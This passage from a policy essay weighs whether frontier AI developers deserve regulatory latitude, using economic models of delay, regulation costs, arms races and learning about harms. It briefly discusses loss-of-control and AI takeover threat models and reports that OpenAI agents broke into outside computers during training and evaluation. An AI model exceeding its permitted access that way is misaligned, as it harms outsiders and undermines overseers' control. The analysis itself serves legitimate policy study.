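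So existing law is adequate for a fraudulent chatbot or a biased hiring tool, but not for harms that victims can't trace or developers can't pay for, which are the ones critics of latitude fear most.

### Three beliefs about delay

If existing law leaves a gap, the case for latitude depends more on premise 6. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention," but detection is useful only if the government can still respond.

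Ball gave the most careful defense of premise 6 in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay he published in his newsletter in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The essay argues that lawmakers should wait for clearer evidence of catastrophic risk, which would lead to a better bill and probably a federal one. Anyone who thinks that this would be too late, Ball writes, has to believe three things:

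- Models will leap from almost no ability to do harm to catastrophic harm, which he puts at about $500 million in damage.
- Nobody will control those models, because a developer releases them as open source from the start, a closed developer guards them badly, open-source companies quickly match them, or a malicious actor builds one.
- Policymakers will remain indifferent while all this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

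Ball finds the leap the most believable of these. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that automatically searches for valuable, badly defended systems could suddenly make large attacks possible.

He is more confident about control. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off customers, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone would spend billions on a model and then give it away knowing it was catastrophic. Hostile governments might build their own, but a lawsuit from California's attorney general wouldn't deter them. That is a fair point against early rules as well as against Ball's critics, since a state law can't restrain a developer in Iran.

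To support the third belief, Ball points to the pandemic, when the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks. He reads the Defense Production Act as allowing the government to seize a laboratory's computers and intellectual property if necessary. He concedes that Washington has handled slow-moving problems badly, such as the federal debt. Much of his argument therefore depends on whether officials see dangerous AI as a sudden emergency or a slow-moving problem. The pandemic is also an odd example of acting in time, because governments moved quickly only after the virus had spread around the world.

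Ball's claim that delay is dangerous only if all three beliefs are true is too strict. If a danger builds up over two years and the government needs three to respond, the response will be late even without a sudden leap. The International AI Safety Report, which a California State Assembly analysis quotes, warns that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible." It mentions sudden leaps as one way this might happen.

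Ball lists four routes to loss of control, so it is also more likely than any single route. If each route had an independent 15 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 48 percent. And critics don't need to believe that officials will be indifferent, because a government can care a great deal about a danger and still act too late or choose the wrong remedy.

Finally, the three beliefs aren't independent, because a leap would leave less time to secure a model and to pass a law. Multiplying their separate chances therefore understates the risk of delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leap has a 30 percent chance, loss of control 50 percent and the government acting too late 20 percent. Multiplying these gives a combined risk of 3 percent. But if a leap raised the other two chances to 70 and 60 percent, the combined risk would be almost 13 percent. Neither figure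 includes disasters that arrive gradually.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Dangerous capabilities grew quickly, but in steps that outsiders could see. Ball noticed one within about a month of SB 1047's final amendments, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason before answering. He told 80,000 Hours that the model convinced him superhuman coding was well within sight, and that this was one reason he came to support SB 53. Anthropic gave its restricted group access to Mythos 19 months after o1-preview appeared, slightly longer than the most time Ball had allowed for policymakers to react.

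Governments also had explicit warnings. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported in June that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected AI to be able to overwhelm those defenses within months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quoted the agencies as saying that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years." CBS News reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology leaders then signed an open letter about a "limited window" for defense. A threat that five governments expect within months seems concrete and near-term enough to meet Thierer's own exception, at least for cyberattacks.

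The record on control is mixed. In a debate hosted by Shapira, Ball doubted that OpenAI, Anthropic or their main competitors would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos gives some support to that trust. But attackers have still found ways to use AI. According to Skinner, the FBI says that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October 2026, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

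One of those tools is ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI to probe a network for weaknesses. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July. It disappeared from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on October 8. But a search of internet records from June 1 to November 24 found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90 percent of which first appeared after the program left GitHub. Some of the panels belong to researchers. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

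ARTEX isn't a frontier model, so it doesn't fit any of Ball's four routes, and SB 1047 wouldn't have covered it. The FBI's warning doesn't refute Ball's 2025 statement that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But the warning shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copies, which is a reason to set the chance of withdrawing latitude in time (q) lower for software that anyone can download.

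On indifference, Ball was right that governments would respond. In October 2026 the British government said it had used AI to help fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its own systems and would consider requiring reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. Its AI minister told developers they should "not release the system" if they couldn't control its risks, according to Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government introduced an amendment to its cybersecurity bill, with consultation and more detailed legislation to follow. The table compares the British response with the main American ones.

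| Warning sign | Response | Delay | New binding duty on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | 12 months | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Mythos, April 2026 | US export-control directive, June 2026 | 2 months | Keep non-citizens off two models |
| Mythos, April 2026 | US executive order, June 2026 | 2 months | None |
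| Five Eyes warning, June 2026 | Amendment to UK cybersecurity bill, October 2026 | 4 months | None yet |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Federal AI statute | None after 8 months | None |

The figure for California is generous, because SB 53 grew out of a bill that predates o1-preview. By the time SB 53 passed, the governor's expert group had also found that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since March 2025, according to the California State Senate.

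Ball had argued that waiting would allow rules "more precisely tailored" to real risks, but he also observed that the federal government "tends to lash out aggressively" when it feels threatened. The June directive, the fastest binding response, seems to fit the second description better. It was also the crudest response, because it sorted users by citizenship, which is a poor guide to whether someone plans an attack.

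Ball's list leaves out the possibility that a government pays close attention to AI and works against regulation, as the Trump administration has done in its campaign against state AI laws. ICLE would go further and have Congress bar states from regulating how developers design, train and test models, following the example of a 1978 airline law that still limits states. If Congress displaced the California and New York laws without replacing them, premise 6 would depend almost entirely on federal officials, who have acted quickly only by executive order and export control.

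## What early rules would cost in lost benefits

The argument for latitude also depends on premise 5, that early rules would destroy large benefits. In the two-period example, the rule took away 4 of the 10 units that benign AI would yield each period. Even in the best case for latitude, where the rule is never repealed and latitude is certain to be withdrawn in time, latitude is the better start only if the rule takes away more than 2.5 units, a quarter of the benefit. If the government has only an even chance of withdrawing latitude in time, that threshold rises to 3.75 units.

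Supporters of early latitude mostly have in mind medical discoveries, scientific progress and economic growth. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI could eventually prevent all those deaths, getting there a month sooner would save about five million lives. Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most, also count everyone who might live over the next several billion years.

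### What rules have cost other industries

Some of the best evidence that legal risk can suppress innovation comes from medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by Vitek failed in large numbers. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. Fearing lawsuits, other suppliers of polymers and silicone began to leave the implant market.

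*When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might explain a decline. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. Implant patenting by American companies also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could buy more easily from foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants probably doesn't explain the result.

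Frontier developers, like DuPont, sell a general-purpose input to many smaller firms. A developer that faced unpredictable lawsuits over medical uses might stop serving medical startups, and it would lose little by doing so. Patenting fell among DuPont's customers but not at DuPont itself. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because its harms are hard to predict and many of the smaller firms would go bankrupt before they could pay for them. This is a serious objection to making developers liable for whatever their customers do, but it doesn't apply to a duty to publish a safety plan, which doesn't make a developer pay for a customer's failure.

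Liability can also encourage innovation by leading companies to invest in safer designs. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, which found that higher liability goes with more research or patenting on average. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their separate study of medical device lawsuits, found no slowdown in companies' patenting and some sign that litigation led to safer devices. Galasso and Luo put the loss from the missing implants at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure doesn't subtract the injuries those implants would have caused.

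French labor law is a closer match for disclosure duties because it imposes mainly administrative work. A company that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that companies just below this threshold were less likely to innovate. These companies also responded with less innovation than others when their export markets grew, apparently because growing would subject them to the rules.

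The three economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The loss was confined to minor inventions, because a company that will cross the limit anyway has reason to aim for an invention big enough to take it well past. They warn in VoxEU's *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* that they measured only the rules' costs and that society might still gain on balance.

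A growing AI company might likewise stay below SB 53's thresholds for revenue or computation. The largest developers are far above the revenue threshold and have no reason to shrink. If the main benefits of frontier AI come from major advances, the French evidence suggests that administrative duties would do little to prevent those advances.

The most alarming results come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new entries fell by 47.2 percent. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the law prevented hits as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would reduce consumer surplus,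 the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32 percent in the long run.

That estimate is above the one-quarter threshold, but it has two weaknesses. The GDPR covered any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever its developer was based, so few unaffected apps were available for comparison. The estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy. Apps became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

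The law also placed a heavy burden on small developers and limited the personal data that many of them used to sell advertising. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. SB 53, by contrast, puts its main duties on a few large companies and doesn't restrict how they earn money. The app study would be a better guide to a rule that reached every business using a frontier model, as parts of Colorado's original act might have done.

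### The trillion-dollar estimate

*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) gives a much larger number. It estimates that differing state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. The paper was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants Congress to preempt those laws. Opponents of state AI laws make the same complaint about a patchwork, so the method is worth examining.

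ITIF counted the privacy restrictions that each state had passed since 2003 and added a fraction of every other state's restrictions. It multiplied the total by a measure of each industry's software spending per worker to get an index, which it compared with industry profits. A one-point rise in the index was associated with 0.39 percent lower profits. ITIF then counted each restriction as one point, even though the index also depends on software spending. It concluded that California's ten new restrictions cost businesses there 3.9 percent of $1.19 trillion in profits, or about $46 billion a year.

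The comparison adjusts for the year, the industry and the size of a state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. California differs from South Dakota in many ways besides its privacy law, and any of them could affect profits. ITIF describes the result as a rough projection.

The trillion-dollar total also assumes that all fifty states pass privacy laws within fifteen years, 32 of them in the first five. Four years after the estimate, Crenshaw (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, counted only 20. Most of the 20 had followed Virginia's model, which should reduce the cost of complying with several laws at once. Crenshaw wants a federal law, so he had no reason to understate how many state laws there were or how much they differed.

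Even a sound estimate of this kind would support a single national law, as ITIF recommends, rather than no law. It would also apply poorly to frontier AI, because California and New York impose similar duties on the same few companies. A developer that has written a safety plan for one state has already done most of what the other requires.

### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

Society usually loses much less from a rule that delays a benefit than from one that prevents it. At the 10 percent interest rate in the widget example, a product that yields $100 a year forever is worth $1,100 if it arrives now and $1,000 if it arrives next year, so the delay loses about 9 percent of its value. If the company abandons the product for good and nobody else builds it, society loses the full $1,100.

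In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they played no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Because patenting never rose above its normal level to make up for the missing years, Galasso and Luo infer that companies had given up some inventions altogether, which is the second kind of loss. These findings support a narrow exemption for suppliers who can't control what their customers build. A frontier developer has more control than a supplier like DuPont did, since it trains the model and can often restrict how customers use it.

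Medicine is the main case in which delay causes a permanent loss. A cure that arrives a year late cannot help people who died during that year. The most ambitious arguments for speed therefore concern AI that could greatly extend life, and anyone making them has to weigh that prospect against the risk that the same AI kills everyone.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should stop using an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. In the model, a planner can turn the AI off at any time and keep the wealth it has already produced.

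Let c be consumption per person, u(c) the well-being it provides, and u′(c) the extra well-being from one more dollar. If AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year, another year of it adds about g × c × u′(c). It also carries a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should continue as long as

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people become richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

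Suppose AI adds 10 percent a year to consumption, the annual extinction risk is 1 percent, and a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. The planner should stop AI development when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, that point comes after 40 years. People are then 55 times richer, but humanity has run a 33 percent risk of extinction.

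The planner should stop much sooner if extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. The first case has a relative risk aversion of 1. If it is 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is about 4 percent. Economists consider both values reasonable, so the model can justify accepting the risk for decades or for only a few years.

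According to Bostrom's summary of Jones, medical progress makes the planner much more willing to take risks. Each extra dollar adds less well-being than the last, but an extra year of healthy life need not lose value in the same way. A planner who cares about people now alive may also accept some risk of extinction to reduce those people's much more certain risk of dying from disease.

Jones's basic model in *The AI Dilemma* doesn't include safety research that would make waiting useful. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include such research, along with growth that doesn't depend on AI. In August 2025, Houlden corrected a coding error in the results and found that a pause was worthwhile under some assumptions.

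The planner's power to stop matters as much as any of these numbers. The planner can always turn the AI off, so in the terms of the two-period example, the chance of withdrawal is 100 percent. A government that couldn't turn the AI off would have to count the extinction risk of every later year before starting, and would accept much less risk.

### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to spread concern about AI, considers the choice from the standpoint of people alive today. His paper covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence were developed successfully, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise that average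 to about 1,400 years.

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have 1,400 if its launch succeeded. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent. The threshold is that high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33 percent.

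Those calculations compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually between zero and several years. It is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless.

The same assumptions give a rough test for any rule that would postpone a launch. People with an average of 40 years left have about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in a given year, so a one-year delay helps them if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by at least about 2.5 percentage points. The threshold is about 0.05 points for a one-week delay, 0.2 for one month, and 22 for ten years. Longer lives after success barely change these thresholds, because the chance of dying before the launch and missing those extra years stays the same.

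Most duties in force in 2026 would cause a short delay or none. A company can publish its safety plan while it trains the model, and it reports incidents after they happen. Anyone who uses Bostrom's calculation against SB 53 would have to show that the law delays medical progress by much more than the time the paperwork takes.

Bostrom's preferred strategy also offers less support for full latitude than readers might infer from the 97 percent figure. In many versions of the model, society does best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers would learn the most during that pause because they could study the real system. If they could also test its safety, the best launch date would depend on the results. Bostrom notes that such tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change what they do.

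Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing toward superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom sets aside future generations in the paper and warns that its calculations don't by themselves support a particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he told one critic that he would not endorse the standpoint of existing people all things considered. A government that also cares about later generations should accept less risk than the paper's model allows, though how much less depends on how it weighs extinction.

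### Does delay preserve options?

Barnett (2026) attacks caution more directly in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He wants faster progress for the sake of people alive today and thinks nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over billions of years. He would still accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. Bostrom's daily death figure implies about 620 million deaths, but the conclusion is the same. Both judgments agree with the thresholds of 2.5 points for a one-year delay and 22 points for a ten-year delay.

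Barnett disputes the idea that society should slow down before any enormous change to keep its options open. On that principle, Britain should have industrialized far more cautiously, and he sees no reason to think humanity would be better off if it had. He also argues that technologies such as aircraft and anesthesia became safer through wide use, not through long pauses for thought.

The Industrial Revolution is a weak test of option value, because eighteenth-century Britain could do little to study the long-term effects of coal before burning it, while AI developers can test a model before they release it. Industrialization also could have turned out well even if speed was the wrong choice given what people knew at the time. Still, people who want to slow AI down, like those who want to postpone a rule, should be able to say what they expect to learn and which decision it might change.

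Barnett also disputes Bostrom's older argument that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology. Bostrom reasons that humanity might spread through space and produce more than 10²³ lives, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would outweigh billions of lives saved by faster progress. Barnett replies that an asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, whereas AI that killed humanity might build a civilization of its own, so the long future need not be empty. He still calls the death of eight billion people an absolute disaster.

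That reply works only if a machine civilization would be about as valuable as a human one. Barnett thinks doubts that machines could be conscious rest on a confusion. He adds that even someone who has these doubts must show that delay would permanently change the far future rather than just postpone an AI takeover.

Bostrom's older argument implies that the value of the far future favors almost any rule that makes extinction less likely. In Barnett's view, the comparison depends on the benefits to living people, and the far future doesn't affect it. Neither view makes the far future a reason for latitude. A longtermist argument for latitude would require something like Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, which Bostrom also summarizes. In that model, faster growth can shorten the dangerous period when people can build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

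### The race with China

Many supporters of latitude say that if the United States adopts rules, China will overtake it. Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." The benefits at stake are military and political power as well as cures and economic growth.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) argues that this case rests on three doubtful assumptions, one of which is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri cites 2025 figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026, but a lead of months is a modest benefit for giving up safety rules.

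The second assumption is that rules slow developers down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, relying heavily on research about environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. The GDPR evidence shows that not every rule has such small effects, so Abiri's reply is convincing only for well-designed rules.

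Finally, supporters assume that winning the race makes the country safer. Abiri answers that without safeguards, a faster developer also spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and may deploy an AGI that nobody can control. But rapid spread also weakens the case for rules. If Chinese developers can match a dangerous ability within months, a rule that binds only American developers may protect people only until then.

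Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, explains why two countries might race to build AGI even if both expect disaster. In Dixit and Pindyck's investment theory, great uncertainty is a reason to wait. But in Tan's model, the winner gains overwhelming power, the loser gets almost nothing, and both suffer if the winner's system causes a catastrophe. Waiting therefore gives a country no protection from its rival's mistakes.

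In a simple version with invented numbers, winning is worth 100 and costs 20, and second place is worth nothing. The winning system has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that does 500 in damage to each country, an average loss of 150. A country that races and wins can expect 100 − 20 − 150 = −70, while one that lets its rival win can expect −150. Each country therefore does better by racing than by letting the other win, even though both would be better off at 0 if neither launched a system.

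| Assumption | Race and win | Let the rival win | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe | 80 | 0 | Race |
| 30 percent risk, whoever wins | −70 | −150 | Race |
| Second place is worth 90 | −70 | −60 | Wait |
| The winner alone pays a further 300 if its system causes a catastrophe | −160 | −150 | Wait |
| A rival with no competitor takes more care, and its risk falls to 10 percent | −70 | −50 | Wait |

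In the first two rows, racing is better by exactly 80, because the catastrophe harms a country equally whether it wins or loses. Tan concludes that even a serious accident wouldn't stop the race, since the winner would still take everything. Waiting becomes worthwhile if second place is worth enough or if the winner itself bears more of the harm from a disaster.

This is a problem for the argument that latitude is justified by the value of waiting for information. In Tan's race, developers launch before the information arrives, so the government may learn about the danger too late to act on it. A liability shield would make this worse by removing liability, one of the two remedies, although even without a shield nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

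Tan's result depends on strong assumptions. Abiri's evidence of rapid copying suggests that second place in AI has been worth a good deal so far. A country that slows down may also let its rival be more careful, as in the last row of the table. But leaders often overestimate how reckless their rivals are, and a country that does so will race even harder.

Supporters of latitude can point out that even a temporary lead makes Bostrom's pause after AGI much easier, which is a stronger reply than claiming that the lead will last. If American developers lead by six months, they can spend up to six months testing a dangerous system before a rival catches up. A rule that had already slowed them by two months would cut that time by a third. An American rule also can't restrain a Chinese laboratory, and Bostrom warns that a pause may move the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative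 states. If the rival then launches an equally dangerous system, Americans bear the same risk with less control over it.

That is a good argument against a long pause by one country alone, and against any rule that slows its developers by months. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to publish a safety plan or report an incident, which takes little time from research. The argument also assumes that the leading developer would use its lead to make the system safe. In Tan's model, a developer that fears losing everything launches as early as it can, and full latitude lets that developer decide when to launch.

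## How a society learns whether the technology is harmful

Premise 2 of the argument for latitude was that leaving developers free produces information about the effects of frontier AI. The two-period example, however, assumed that everyone learns the truth after one period under either policy, even if nobody deploys AI widely. On that assumption, latitude has no advantage as a source of information.

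Economists disagree about whether that assumption is right. In some models, knowledge comes with time, whatever the scale of deployment (learning by waiting), so a government has a reason to go slowly. In others, people find out about harms only by building and deploying the technology at scale (learning by doing), so a government can have a reason to hurry.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster," such as mass unemployment or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks, after which it keeps doing damage in every sector that uses it. Some of those sectors will be unable to switch back. The paper gives the example of secondary schools, which may find it impossible to remove language models even after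 it becomes clear that they harm learning.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive. While nothing happens, μ changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ).

The minus sign means that μ falls with each year that passes without a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years on average, so λ is 0.05. μ falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year and reaches 8 percent after 20 years. It falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the new technology or none does.

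A planner who cares about the whole society should let a sector switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g) + (d − 1) × N / (ρ − G)].

N and O are what the sector can produce with the new and old technologies, which grow at rates G and g. The damage after a disaster is d times N, the discount rate is ρ, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. (The full condition also allows the new technology to suit some sectors better than others.)

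The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector, multiplied by what a trapped sector loses. A trapped sector permanently loses the old technology's output and suffers damage greater than the new technology's output. The case for going slowly depends entirely on irreversibility, because if every sector could switch back (η = 0), the right side would be zero and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was even slightly better.

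Faster growth in the new technology raises both sides of the condition. The gain from switching grows faster, but so does the damage in a trapped sector, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a lasting loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, while one that grows by 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times that amount. A short delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the technology's value lies far in the future.

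The table applies the condition to Acemoglu and Lensman's example. Damage is spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times output, half of the sectors that switch can't switch back, and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Best share of sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Best share if it grows 3.8% a year |
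|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology is slightly ahead at year 20, when it is already much better than the old one, but well behind by year 30. This surprising result holds only if the damage is large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Someone who expects modest harm from AI can therefore use the same model to argue for faster adoption.

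Private companies would switch sooner than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. In one version of the example, companies bear between 45 and 100 percent of the damage. At the slower growth rate, every sector has then switched by year 31, about 12 years sooner than under the planner. The companies may also switch in the wrong order. For instance, a social media platform might profit from AI-made disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy.

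Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mainly for simplicity, that society learns by waiting whether a technology is harmful. They think this assumption is reasonable because people can recognize many misuses before a technology spreads widely, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning.

### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces that assumption. In its two-period model, a planner chooses how much AI society adopts, from none (x = 0) to full adoption (x = 1). If AI is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability x, so there is no chance of finding out without some adoption.

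Suppose full adoption yields a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI also does damage of 3, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. The probability of harm is μ. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if 1 − 3μ is positive, so μ must be below 0.33.

Now suppose the planner can learn and can also reverse adoption. Full adoption yields an average of 1 − 3μ in the first period and reveals the truth. If AI is harmful, the planner stops and gets nothing more. If it is benign, the planner continues and gets 1. The total is

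(1 − 3μ) + 0.9 × (1 − μ) = 1.9 − 3.9μ,

which is positive as long as μ is below about 0.49. At a harm probability of 40 percent, society can expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, but the prospect of continuing if AI proves benign is worth 0.54. The early loss is the cost of an experiment. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where the general formula needs a plus, which would put the limit at 0.90. At that probability full adoption actually loses 1.61.)

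The calculation changes if the planner can expand adoption but never reduce it. After a warning, society is stuck with x and suffers a net loss of 2x in the second period. Without a warning, the planner expands to full adoption, which is a mistake if AI is harmful after all. The total value is

x(1 − 3μ) + 0.9 × [(1 − μ) − 2μ(1 − x) − 2μx²].

The terms in square brackets cover benign AI, harmful AI that gives no warning, and harmful AI that gives one. The best first-period choice is x = (1 − 1.2μ) / 3.6μ, or full adoption if that formula gives more than 1, which happens when the probability of harm is below about 0.21. Above that, the planner should adopt partially, to keep some of society free of the technology while watching its effects on the rest.

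Partial adoption stops being worthwhile at a harm probability of about 37 percent, where the best adoption share drops from 41 percent straight to zero. The draft's formula puts this limit at 42 percent because it tests only whether a first period without observed harm would justify expanding, not whether the experiment is better than never adopting AI. At a harm probability of 40 percent, the best such experiment does about 0.09 worse than never adopting, so the planner should not adopt AI.

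| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption without learning | With learning, reversible | With learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Irreversibility makes an optimist more careful, as in the rows for 25 and 30 percent. At 35 percent, a planner who would otherwise refuse AI altogether should try some because of what society would learn.

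In a plain-language summary, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes this as the precautionary argument "turned on its head," which is true of the reversible case. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), written for a general audience, is more cautious. It accepts that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small experiments that reveal harms while society can still limit the damage.

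The model gives supporters of latitude a reason to deploy AI even without confidence that it is safe. But it assumes a planner who sees every warning and, in the reversible case, can stop deployment at once. A government that grants latitude has to arrange for both abilities.

### What tests can find and what only use can find

Gans also considers "lab learning," in which tests can reveal harm without any adoption. Suppose adoption is irreversible, the probability of harm is 30 percent, and tests have an even chance of exposing harmful AI. Waiting one period for the test results is worth 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the best experiment by adoption, which puts 59 percent of the technology into use. Even fairly weak tests can therefore be better than deployment when adoption is irreversible.

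Gans expects tests to work well when a system behaves in the real world as it did in the laboratory, and badly when its effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behavior once millions of people use it. In schools, AI may discourage students at first and later give them a personal tutor, and a trial might detect only the discouragement.

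Testing can reveal some of frontier AI's harms before release, but others appear only once many people use it. Anthropic knew that Mythos could find software vulnerabilities before it gave outsiders access, whereas no laboratory test could measure what chatbots will do to hiring or to a generation of students. Tests can at least partly reveal most of the harms that critics of latitude worry about most, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Learning by doing is therefore a better argument for letting schools and businesses try AI than for letting a developer release a dangerous model to see what happens. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes a similar proposal, in which a regulator can require testing in a sandbox and then decide whether the developer may release the system.

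Frontier AI fits neither model well. Both treat harmfulness as a single fact that society gradually discovers. But developers replace their AI systems within months, and a year without known harm from one system is weaker evidence about a successor with new abilities. What a government has learned may be out of date by the time it acts.

The models also assume that a laboratory can't hurt anyone outside it. In Gans's version, the only drawback of a test is the time it takes. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside computers during training and evaluation. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet at those stages. That should protect outsiders, but it also makes the tests less like how customers will use the agents.

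### When silence is not good news

In both models, the absence of bad news makes AI look safer. In Gans's model, one period of full adoption without a warning proves that AI is benign. The lack of a warning is that informative only if harm appears quickly, someone notices it, and that person tells the government.

Let s be the probability that all three happen when society fully adopts a harmful AI. In the reversible case, the value of full adoption falls to 1.9 − 3.9μ − 1.8μ(1 − s), because a planner who receives no warning continues using the harmful technology. If s is 1, full adoption is worthwhile up to a harm probability of 0.49, as before. The limit falls to 0.40 if s is one half, and to 0.33 if s is zero, the same as with no learning. Hiding half of the warnings therefore removes more than half of the increase in acceptable risk that comes from learning.

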